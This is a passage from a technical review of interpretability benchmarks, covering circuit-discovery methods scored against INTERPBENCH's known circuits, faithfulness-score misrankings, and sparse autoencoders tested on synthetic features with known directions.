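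Training scores alone are weak evidence that a network carries the chosen circuit, so Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of every component in their 16 main networks. A component's effect is the fraction of swaps that change the network's answer, or change it by at least 0.05 if the answer is numerical. In the networks trained with plain IIT, many components outside the circuit had large effects, so the problem in the 3x + 2 example also occurs in practice. In the compiled networks and those trained with Strict IIT, components outside the circuit had almost no effect. The largest such effect in any Strict IIT network was 9%, in `frac_prevs`.

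Most components inside the circuit changed the answer on every swap, but some did not. In the task that returns its input, at least one component labelled as part of the circuit had no measurable effect. A discovery method that left it out would score lower, even though the network barely uses that component.

For comparison, they ran the same test on the circuit reconstructed from GPT-2 for indirect object identification. Swapping a component inside the circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. They left out the first MLP layer, which the original circuit study did not examine, although its effect was 99.9%.

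They then repeated the test on their own networks with two kinds of replacement not used in training: a component's average activation (mean ablation) and zeros (zero ablation). The table shows, for six of the 16 networks, the largest effect of any single component outside the circuit. The last column gives each network's accuracy when all components outside the circuit are mean-ablated at once.

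| Task | Swap | Average | Zeros | Accuracy with all outside components averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 89% |
| Detect spam | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

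With averages, as with swaps, the effects of single components separate the circuit from the rest of the network, except for the inactive component in the task that returns its input. With zeros, at least one component outside the circuit affects the answer in eight of the 16 networks, and in four of those it has a larger effect than some component inside the circuit. In the spam detector, the only components that have any effect are outside the circuit.

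Constant contributions could explain much of this. If a component always outputs 2, replacing its output with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the 2. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit with large effects when zeroed had small activations that varied little, which fits this explanation. They could not explain all of these components, and say they do not understand the role of the last MLP layer in one network.

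Constant contributions cannot explain the last column. If the outside components' activations were constant, replacing them all with their averages would not change the network's behavior. Instead, accuracy fell to between 63% and 97% in 12 of the 14 networks that choose among categories, and it fell further in the two that return numbers. In the abbreviation network, for example, no outside component matters alone under any of the three replacements, yet replacing them all with their averages lowers its accuracy by a quarter.

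Gupta and colleagues argue that replacing many activations at once can push any network into states it never normally enters. The 0% for `frac_prevs` is also partly due to the strict tolerance. Accuracy rises to 84% if answers may be off by 0.25, although that is a large error when the correct answers lie between 0 and 1. Effects too small to count individually may also add up. Whatever the cause, faithfulness tests replace everything outside a circuit at once, so a researcher who ran one on `frac_prevs` with averages and the strict tolerance would reject the reference circuit itself.

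These checks support the answer key for claims about which individual components change the network's answer when their activations are swapped, but they give less support to the claim that the circuit could do the task alone. Another circuit might also describe the same network equally well, a problem discussed later.

### Are the networks realistic?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with transformers that they trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For `frac_prevs`, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight histograms of the ordinary network and the Strict IIT network was 0.16. Between those of the ordinary network and the compiled one, it was 6.87.

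They also compared how the networks respond to ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a method that removes connections whose effect on the output is below a threshold. At each of a range of thresholds, they replaced the activation of every component ACDC had rejected with its average and recorded the network's accuracy. They then correlated these accuracies between different kinds of network. Across five tasks, the average correlation with ordinary networks was 0.80 for networks trained with Strict IIT and 0.57 for compiled networks.

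The networks therefore resemble trained ones more closely than Tracr's do, as expected, since gradient descent produced them. The histograms show how many weights of each size there are but not how they are arranged. Networks trained with plain IIT did slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), even though some of their computation happened outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between IIT and Strict IIT too small to support a conclusion.

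The ordinary networks in this comparison are also tiny transformers that each perform one algorithm, so the comparison is no evidence that the testbed resembles a language model, which performs many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on INTERPBENCH because networks with so few features would be a poor test of a method for separating many.

### Several circuits in one network

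Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to close part of this gap by training several known circuits into one transformer and making them share MLP layers. They hoped the shared layers would develop polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Researchers could then use such a network to test whether a sparse autoencoder separates features whose role is known.

They designed circuits by hand for four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing repeated neighbours, and removing every token that has appeared before. A token at the start of each input indicates the task, and a spare attention head is assigned to read it. Each circuit has its own attention heads, and the circuits share only the MLP layers.

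Combining tasks complicates interchange interventions. If the base input consists of letters and the source consists of brackets, swapping the task token makes the bracket program process letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore replaced any token outside the task's vocabulary with a random one from inside it. They could have swapped only between inputs for the same task, but then no intervention would have tested the head that reads the task token.

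Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed Strict IIT. The original procedure updates the weights three times for each batch of data, once for each loss. They added the losses together and made one update, after reducing the weight the optimiser gave to past gradients so that training would still converge. The original strictness loss also swaps only one unmapped component at a time, and they suspected that unmapped components could learn to compensate for one another. They therefore swapped each unmapped component with 50% probability, so that several would usually change together. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 networks they added later. The 16 main networks had already been trained by swapping one unmapped component at a time, which might be one reason why averaging all their unmapped components does so much damage.

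Anders and Garriga-Alonso released their networks but ran out of time to train sparse autoencoders on them or check whether their neurons were polysemantic. They point out that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it could have missed them, or Strict IIT might not have created them. The map fixes which MLP layer does a step but not how the layer represents the result, so knowing a network's circuit doesn't automatically reveal its features.

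### Does the approach scale?

Later projects have used Strict IIT mainly to train more networks with a single circuit each. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a new network for indirect object identification, because a known circuit makes it possible to count how many of the connections a method reports are correct. The network has only six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions, yet training took 70 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses Strict IIT to train many networks of different sizes to implement the same program, and notes that the larger ones may contain many mechanisms that contribute nothing to that program.

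*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried the procedure on 30 more programs from TracrBench, and only eight yielded usable networks. One program didn't compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. A published collection of such networks may therefore overrepresent programs that are easy to train into a transformer.

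Gupta has become pessimistic about the whole approach. In his retrospective, he writes that it took far too long to get working even on Tracr programs, and that the number of interventions needed grows very rapidly if every part of a larger network has to behave as specified. He calls the project elegant but "completely useless". That is too harsh, because the benchmark has already revealed differences between circuit-discovery methods, but the failure rate on new programs supports his doubts about scaling to larger networks.

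Researchers can avoid this difficulty by specifying less of the mechanism in advance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 language models trained on ordinary text, in which exactly K neurons are active in an MLP layer at a time. The layer's output is therefore a sum of K known vectors, which researchers can compare with the parts that a sparse autoencoder finds. But these models have no reference circuit, because training still determines what each neuron responds to and how the neurons work together.

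## How well do circuit discovery methods recover known circuits?

A circuit discovery method takes a network and a task and returns a set of edges between the network's components. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so any component can directly affect any later one. The smallest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 small, has about 32,000 edges. Researchers first searched for circuits by hand, intervening on one connection after another. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this search with ACDC and compared it with older methods that they adapted to the same purpose.

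### How the methods choose edges

All of these methods use pairs of inputs, one clean and one corrupted. For example, the clean input might be "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. The corrupted input is a similar sentence that doesn't favor any particular ending. The methods also need a measure of how much the output has changed, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

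ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the signal on that edge with its value on the corrupted input. It removes the edge permanently if

D_KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where G is the full network, H is what remains of the graph so far, and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Earlier removals stay in force during later tests, so the order of testing can matter.

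Subnetwork probing (SP) adjusts all components together. It gives each one a number m between 0 and 1 and sets its activation to

m × (clean activation) + (1 − m) × (corrupted activation).

Gradient descent then adjusts the values of m to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty, scaled by a coefficient λ, for keeping components. At the end, SP rounds each m to 0 or 1, and an edge counts as part of the circuit if the components at both ends are kept. Edgewise SP gives each edge its own m instead.

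Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

| (z_u(x) − z_u(x′)) · ∂F/∂v_in |,

averaged over the input pairs. Here z_u(x) and z_u(x′) are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted inputs, F is the output measure, and ∂F/∂v_in is the gradient of F with respect to v's input. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each input pair, whereas ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. However, a gradient describes only the effect of a small change, and replacing an activation can be a large one.

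EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) addresses this by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean states. Gupta and colleagues used 10 points.

The methods can disagree, as a small example shows. Suppose components A and B each send 1 to an output node on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The node adds the two numbers but can't output more than 1, so either signal alone is enough to produce an output of 1. The edges from A and B to the node both belong to the true circuit.

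If ACDC tests A's edge first, removing it leaves the output at 1, so ACDC drops that edge. Removing B's edge would then reduce the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. SP's objective also favors dropping one of the two edges, because keeping both increases the sparsity penalty without improving the output.

EAP misses both edges. On the clean input the sum is 2, so a small change to either signal has no effect on the output, and both gradients are zero. EAP-IG finds both edges because it averages the gradients as the two signals rise together from 0 to 1. The output rises over the first half of this path and is flat over the second, so the average gradient and the score for each edge are both 0.5.

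ACDC's circuit reproduces the output perfectly in this example but contains only half of the mechanism. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have kept A's edge instead. Conmy and colleagues found one case in their experiments where the testing order affected the results.

### Scoring a method against the reference circuit

When a model's circuit is known, researchers can treat circuit discovery as classifying each edge as inside or outside that circuit. They vary the method's threshold and, for each resulting circuit, record the fraction of the known circuit's edges it includes and the fraction of all other edges it includes. Plotting the first rate against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The usual score is the area under this curve (AUROC).

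For a method that ranks edges, the area under the ROC curve is the share of pairs, each with one true and one false edge, in which the true edge ranks higher. Suppose a network has eight edges, and a method ranks the three true ones 1st, 2nd and 5th. The first two each rank above all five false edges, and the third ranks above three of them. The true edge therefore ranks higher in 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of the 15 pairs, which gives a score of 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

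A method can score high and still return a poor circuit when most edges are false. In a network with 1,000 edges and 20 true ones, a method that ranks 20 false edges first and the true ones next scores 0.98, but a researcher who kept its top 20 edges would have none of the circuit's edges.

ACDC and SP return a separate circuit for each value of τ or λ rather than a single ranking. Each circuit gives one point, and researchers have to join the points into a curve. Conmy and colleagues joined them pessimistically, giving a method no credit for true edges between one point and the next. A method that returns only a few distinct circuits can therefore score below 0.5 without being worse than chance.

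### Two compiled networks in 2023

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and SP on five tasks. They also tested a gradient-based method called head importance scoring, which is essentially attribution patching applied to components instead of edges. Three of the tasks used circuits that people had reconstructed in language models, so only the two Tracr networks had known answers. One computes the fraction of "x" tokens so far (`frac_prevs`), and the other reverses a list. With corrupted activations as the replacement, the edge scores were low:

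| Task | ACDC | Head importance | SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Reverse a list | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC did best on the reversal task, but these figures put head importance well ahead.

With zeros as the replacement, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at every threshold above zero. This is probably because swapping an activation reveals an edge only if the edge's signal differs between the two inputs. Both programs depend on token positions, which are the same on every input of a given length. Swapping the position signal therefore changes nothing, and ACDC discards an edge that the program needs. Replacing the signal with zeros removes it and changes the output, so ACDC keeps the edge. Zeros also do no harm elsewhere in a compiled network, because unused components already output zero. This result is a poor guide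 to trained networks, where a component may output a constant that others depend on.

The 2023 tests also included a network with no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues ran the methods on a small language model that can continue repeated patterns in text, and on a version of it with its weights reset. All the methods did better on the trained model. But head importance and SP with zeros, and to some extent SP with corrupted activations, still found subgraphs that matched the reset network's output fairly well. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

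### Sixteen trained networks

Two networks are too few to rank methods, and ACDC and SP had performed about equally well on the full set of five tasks. Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 16 main INTERPBENCH networks, which they had trained to implement known circuits, and added edgewise SP, EAP and EAP-IG. They specified the circuits in terms of whole attention heads, but the discovery methods treat a head's queries, keys and values separately, so a head counted as found if a method selected any of its parts.

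ACDC came out ahead of most of the alternatives:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no advantage. The clearest new result is that ACDC beats node SP, which the 2023 comparison could not show. Plain EAP performed worse than every other method, including EAP-IG.

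The result for edgewise SP looks odd, since an effect size of 0.54 is almost no advantage. Gupta and colleagues say they used a Mann–Whitney test, which ignores that all methods ran on the same networks. However, their p-values fit a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Their smallest p-value, about 0.00003, is exactly the minimum this test can give with 16 pairs. A paired test can detect a small advantage if it recurs on most networks. But a p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence after ten comparisons between methods.

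Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC" on these tasks, but their evidence shows only that 16 networks were too few to reveal a difference. On a network that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC, and the researchers could not explain why.

ACDC's advantage over node SP is also partly due to how researchers score edges. Suppose a circuit is a chain of four components, A to B to C to D, in a network where each component also connects directly to every later one. Even if node SP finds exactly those four components, its circuit will include all six edges between them, three of which are false. ACDC can drop those three. Edgewise SP can also drop individual edges, and it performed nearly as well as ACDC.

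Gupta and colleagues suggest that SP and EAP did worse than ACDC because the networks have very small gradients, possibly a result of training them to 100% on both intervention scores. But uniformly small gradients would not change EAP's score, because shrinking every edge's estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. The gradients must be misleadingly small on some edges that matter, as in the example with A and B. EAP-IG's much better results fit this explanation, because it also measures gradients away from the flat region. The explanation works less well for SP, since the edgewise version also relies on gradients.

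ACDC usually scored lower on these trained networks than on the compiled versions of the same programs. Its edge score was higher on the trained network for only five tasks, so a good result on Tracr networks probably overstates how well ACDC does on trained ones.

### Can the faithfulness score recognise a better circuit?

Researchers can calculate AUROC only if they know the circuit. On ordinary networks, they usually choose between circuits by faithfulness. Faithfulness also guides the search, since ACDC keeps or removes each edge based on how much removing it increases the divergence. A better search algorithm won't help if the worse circuit gets the better faithfulness score, so Geng and colleagues tested the score separately from the search. They scored pairs of existing circuits and checked which circuit in each pair did better.

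They used ten INTERPBENCH networks, all from the group that Gupta and colleagues added after their own evaluation, and four tasks in pretrained language models. For each task, they replaced some components of the reference circuit, edges in most tasks, with the same number from outside it. They replaced one component, or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of the total, and made 30 random versions at each level where possible. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, so a circuit couldn't do better by keeping more of the network.

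INTERPBENCH specifies which components belong to a circuit, but Geng and colleagues needed a reference circuit defined by edges. They kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, because copying only the listed edges changed what the circuit computed. For the network that reverses a sequence, this expanded the reference circuit from 14 edges to 177.

Each circuit then received two scores. The first, F, measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, with the signals outside the circuit replaced by values from other inputs (resampling), by averages or by zeros. The second, Q, was the share of the full model's answers that the circuit reproduced on 100 new prompts. For the task about years, Q instead measured how often the circuit chose a later year. Q was always measured with resampling. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

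The table shows how often this happened between two edited circuits:

| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Choosing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing a Python docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Predicting an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Ten INTERPBENCH tasks (range) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

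Errors were also more serious with zero ablation. In the misranked INTERPBENCH pairs, choosing the higher-ranked circuit led to a median loss in Q of 13.7 percentage points with zero ablation, compared with 0.5 with resampling. Two other common measures of faithfulness, based on differences between the scores or probabilities of right and wrong answers, had similar problems.

Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to context distortion. When an experimenter replaces the signals that a circuit normally receives from the rest of the network, its components get unusual inputs, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. For example, a component of the true circuit may depend on a constant contribution from outside the circuit, which Strict IIT allows. Replacing the outside signals with zeros removes that constant, so the true circuit fails, and an altered circuit that depends less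 on the constant can get a better score. This may be one reason zeros misrank so many pairs on INTERPBENCH.

### Circuits from real searches

Random edits might produce circuits that no search would return. Geng and colleagues therefore ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise SP 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, which gave 1,680 circuits, all the same size as their reference. They compared circuits from the same method on the same task. These were the misranking rates:

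| Method | Pretrained models: resampling | Averages | Zeros | INTERPBENCH: resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| Edgewise SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

Under resampling, the error rates on pretrained models run from 13.2% to 24.4%, but most of these errors involve only a small loss in Q. The median loss was 0.67 points on the pretrained models and 0.11 points on INTERPBENCH. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs on pretrained models, and 2 of the 1,310 on INTERPBENCH, involved a loss of five points or more. For indirect object identification, Q comes from 100 prompts with three resampled runs each, so 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Some of these pairs could easily change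 order with a new set of prompts.

To test the explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of these circuits that F misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They restored some of the replaced signals to their normal values, leaving the circuits unchanged, and checked whether F now ranked the circuit with the higher Q first. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, starting with 80% of the groups of excluded connections and going down to 5%. They looked for a set that corrected the ranking on the first 100 prompts, then tested it on the others.

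In 96 of the 100 cases, Geng and colleagues found a set that corrected the ranking on both. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, typically the inputs to a single component. This is good evidence that replaced signals can determine which circuit scores better, but weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error, because they ran no matched random controls. With 50 attempts, a similar search might also reverse many correct rankings. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself.

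### Is the circuit with the higher Q really better?

Q also measures behaviour under resampling, which builds in part of resampling's advantage over averages and zeros. When F uses resampling too, both scores come from circuits running in the same kind of altered context. The remaining disagreements arise because the two scores use different prompts, and because F compares whole probability distributions while Q depends only on the chosen answer, which can change after a small shift in probability or stay the same after a large one.

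Geng and colleagues defend Q by showing that it falls as they replace more of a reference circuit's edges. For the network that reverses a sequence, average Q is 98% for the reference circuit, 94% with one edge replaced, 52% with a fifth replaced and 4% with half replaced. Q therefore detects serious damage to the mechanism. But they acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and that their results concern only behaviour.

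In Geng and colleagues' own INTERPBENCH results, the reference circuit for the same sequence-reversing network has a Q of 97.8%, while the 30 circuits found by EAP-IG average 100%, so Q ranks the known circuit below all of them. With zero ablation, the reference scored higher on faithfulness than every EAP-IG circuit, and Geng and colleagues counted all 30 pairs as misranked. The same thing happened with every EAP-IG circuit on two other networks, for a total of 85 pairs. If the aim is to recover the mechanism, the faithfulness rankings are correct for all 85.

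Other errors are failures by either standard, because the circuit that scores better both departs from the known mechanism and behaves less like the model. In the earlier example where using zeros misranked 71.7% of pairs, the reference circuit had a Q of 99.9%, but altered circuits that did far worse scored better on faithfulness.

The edited circuits would allow a more direct test of recovery, because Geng and colleagues know exactly how much of the reference each one retains. They could have counted how often the circuit with less of the true mechanism scores higher on faithfulness, but they used only Q to decide which circuit was better.

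## Do sparse autoencoders recover features that are known?

Circuit discovery methods identify which components of a network matter for a task, but not what those components represent. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work out what they represent, including when auditing language models for hidden behaviour. Several groups have tested how well SAEs do this by using artificial activations whose features the groups chose themselves.

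### Storing features in too few dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on inputs x that are lists of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and b contains a learned constant for each feature. Training minimises the sum of I_i (x_i − x′_i)² over all features and inputs, where I_i is the importance of feature i. Column i of W is the direction in which the network stores feature i, so researchers can read the true directions from the weights.

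The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h = 1 and Wᵀh = (1, −1), which ReLU turns into the correct answer, (1, 0). If only the second is active, h = −1 and the output is (0, 1), also correct. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel and the network outputs (0, 0). The scheme therefore works well when the two features rarely occur together. It also depends on ReLU, which removes the −1. Elhage and colleagues show that a network without ReLU gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions.

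Most tests of SAEs skip this network and use synthetic activations made directly from randomly drawn directions.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation a into a list f of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild a from that list:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The entries of f are called latents. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the SAE's estimate of one feature direction. In the standard design, σ is ReLU and the training loss is

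‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_j f_j.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' values and so favours descriptions with little total activity. The columns of W_dec usually have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the latents smaller.

Other designs encourage sparsity differently:

| Design | How it works |
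|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents for each sample |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest latents across a batch of samples, so that k are active on average |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero |
| Matryoshka | Also trains the first 128 latents, say, to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 512, and so on |
| Matching Pursuit | Chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained |

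### Scoring recovery

If the true directions are known, researchers can compare them with the SAE's decoder directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scores each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction. A perfect match scores 1, but in 100 dimensions the best of 3,200 random directions would still score about 0.35.

This measure can match two features to the same latent. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair latents with features one to one, choose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and report the average similarity of the pairs.

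They also check whether each latent fires on the right samples. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that occur when its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Suppose a feature occurs in 100 samples, and a latent fires on 60 of them and on 15 samples without the feature. Its precision is 60/75 = 0.8 and its recall is 60/100 = 0.6. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.69.

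### When the wrong features cost less

An SAE can reconstruct its data perfectly and still learn the wrong features. Suppose the directions a and b are at right angles and have length 1, and feature b occurs only together with feature a. The data then contain a and a + b but never b alone. Here are the L1 costs of two possible dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Cost of a | Cost of a + b |
|---|---|---|
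| a and b (the true features) | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the wrong dictionary. Limiting the number of active latents wouldn't help, because the wrong dictionary needs only one latent to represent a + b, while the true dictionary needs two.

An ordinary encoder can produce the wrong dictionary. If x_a and x_b are the amounts of a and b in the activation, the first latent computes ReLU(x_a − x_b), which is 1 on a alone and 0 on a + b. The second computes √2 x_b. If b is weaker than a, with strength t below 1, the reconstruction is still exact and the L1 penalty is 1 + 0.41t, compared with 1 + t for the true features.

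The second latent fires exactly when b is present, so its precision and recall for b are perfect, but its direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with b. A researcher who used it to add b to an activation would add a as well. The first latent has exactly the right direction for a but does not fire on a + b. If b accompanies a half the time, the first latent's recall for a is 0.5, so a researcher who used it to detect a would miss half the cases.

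This can happen whenever one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". When the general latent fails to fire in such cases, it is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured it in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, using features such as "begins with L". A latent for this feature might not fire on "lion" because the latent for "lion" already includes the first-letter direction. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. The paper also found feature splitting, in which a larger SAE uses several latents to represent what a smaller one represents with a single latent.

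SAEs may also learn a latent for a common combination of features that can occur separately. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to demonstrate this with two-dimensional data. A commenter pointed out a problem with the data, and one of the post's authors agreed that the post had misidentified the true features of the first dataset. The SAE had therefore not learned composed features from that dataset.

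Even with artificial data, we have to justify calling one set of directions the true features. In the example above, a and b count as the true features because the data were generated from them, even though a and a + b describe the data more sparsely. Elhage and colleagues also lack a definition of a feature that they are confident in, though they say that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat + car" seems to be a mixture. In a real network, we could ask whether later layers use b separately from a. Synthetic activations have no later layers, so we can only go by how they were generated.

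### Independent features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* removes the problem of features that occur together by making all the features independent. Each activation is

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i,

where f_i is the direction of feature i, b_i is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and c_i is its strength, typically close to 1. The experimenters gave every SAE the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct average number of active ones (20), which nobody knows for a language model.

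In one version of the data, every feature is active in 0.625% of samples. TopK recovered 99.9% of these features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the three designs mentioned earlier, recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

In the other version, some features are far more common than others, as seems to be true in language models. The most common can occur in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

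These percentages count rare and common features equally. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all firings, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct much of the data after learning only a small set of common features. This does little to help a researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one that is active only when a backdoor is triggered.

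*Sanity Checks* attributes TopK's success to its strict limit. TopK has to describe every sample with 20 latents, whereas BatchTopK can use 30 on one and 10 on another, which gives its training more room to find alternative solutions. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The limit also doesn't match the data exactly, since the number of active features usually varies between about 15 and 25. TopK's near-perfect score on equally common features shows that the activations contain enough information to find them, so the other designs must have failed because of how they work or how the experimenters trained them.

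The paper also concludes that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data, because it did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B. On that model, the paper compares normal SAEs with restricted ones, including some whose decoder directions were kept close to their random starting values. For BatchTopK, these nearly random SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of editing the model's answers, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs, and 0.88 compared with 0.90 on automated ratings of interpretability. Restricted versions of TopK were also competitive with the normal version. But the paper's main conclusion is that such measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. If that is right, they also can't show that TopK lost its advantage in recovering features.

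### Correlated and hierarchical features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave SynthSAEBench 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 hierarchies. A feature in a hierarchy can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. The benchmark also adds random correlations between features. The features' base rates follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common features and many rare ones, and range from 40% down to 0.05%.

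The features also overlap, with an average cosine of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. For the data in *Sanity Checks*, this average works out to over 0.35, because 3,200 features share only 100 dimensions. Neither dataset is harder in every respect, which complicates the claim that failure on such data implies failure on language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs 4,096 latents, too few to have one for every feature. They argue that this is realistic because SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained each SAE design five times at each of several sparsity levels.

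Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering both directions and firings, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered directions and firings poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed similarly to each other and ranked between the other two on both recovery and reconstruction. Logistic regression classifiers trained on the same activations, with the true firings as labels, reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison favours the classifiers, which had labels and covered only the 4,096 most common features. Still, it shows that a simple linear method can read the firings from the activations much more accurately than the SAEs do.

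Matching Pursuit's result has a simple likely explanation. At each step, it finds the latent whose direction d best fits the remainder r, the part of the activation it has not yet explained, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

r_new = r − (d · r) d.

Suppose the remainder comes from a feature that has no latent in the SAE, and the closest latent has a cosine of 0.15 with that feature. Choosing that latent removes 0.15², or about 2%, of the remaining squared error, even though the latent's own feature is absent. With a cosine of 0.3, it would remove 9%. False firings can therefore reduce the error more when features overlap more.

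Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 to test the effect of overlap between features, which increases as dimensions are removed. With more overlap, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features' directions and firings less well. The other designs explained less of the variance. On a language model, where the true features are unknown, researchers would have seen only Matching Pursuit's improvement in reconstruction.

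Two other experiments show why a single score isn't enough. When the strength of each feature varied more, every design recovered the features' directions better but their firings worse, because weak firings are hard to tell apart from interference. When correlations between features were stronger, most SAEs explained more of the variance but their F1 fell slightly, probably because they merged correlated features into one latent, as in the example with a and b.

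SynthSAEBench reproduces several effects that researchers had already seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse.
- SAE latents detect concepts less accurately than supervised classifiers.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

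These matches make the benchmark more credible, but they are only matches in rankings and trends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so an F1 of 0.88 on the benchmark is not an estimate of the F1 on a language model.

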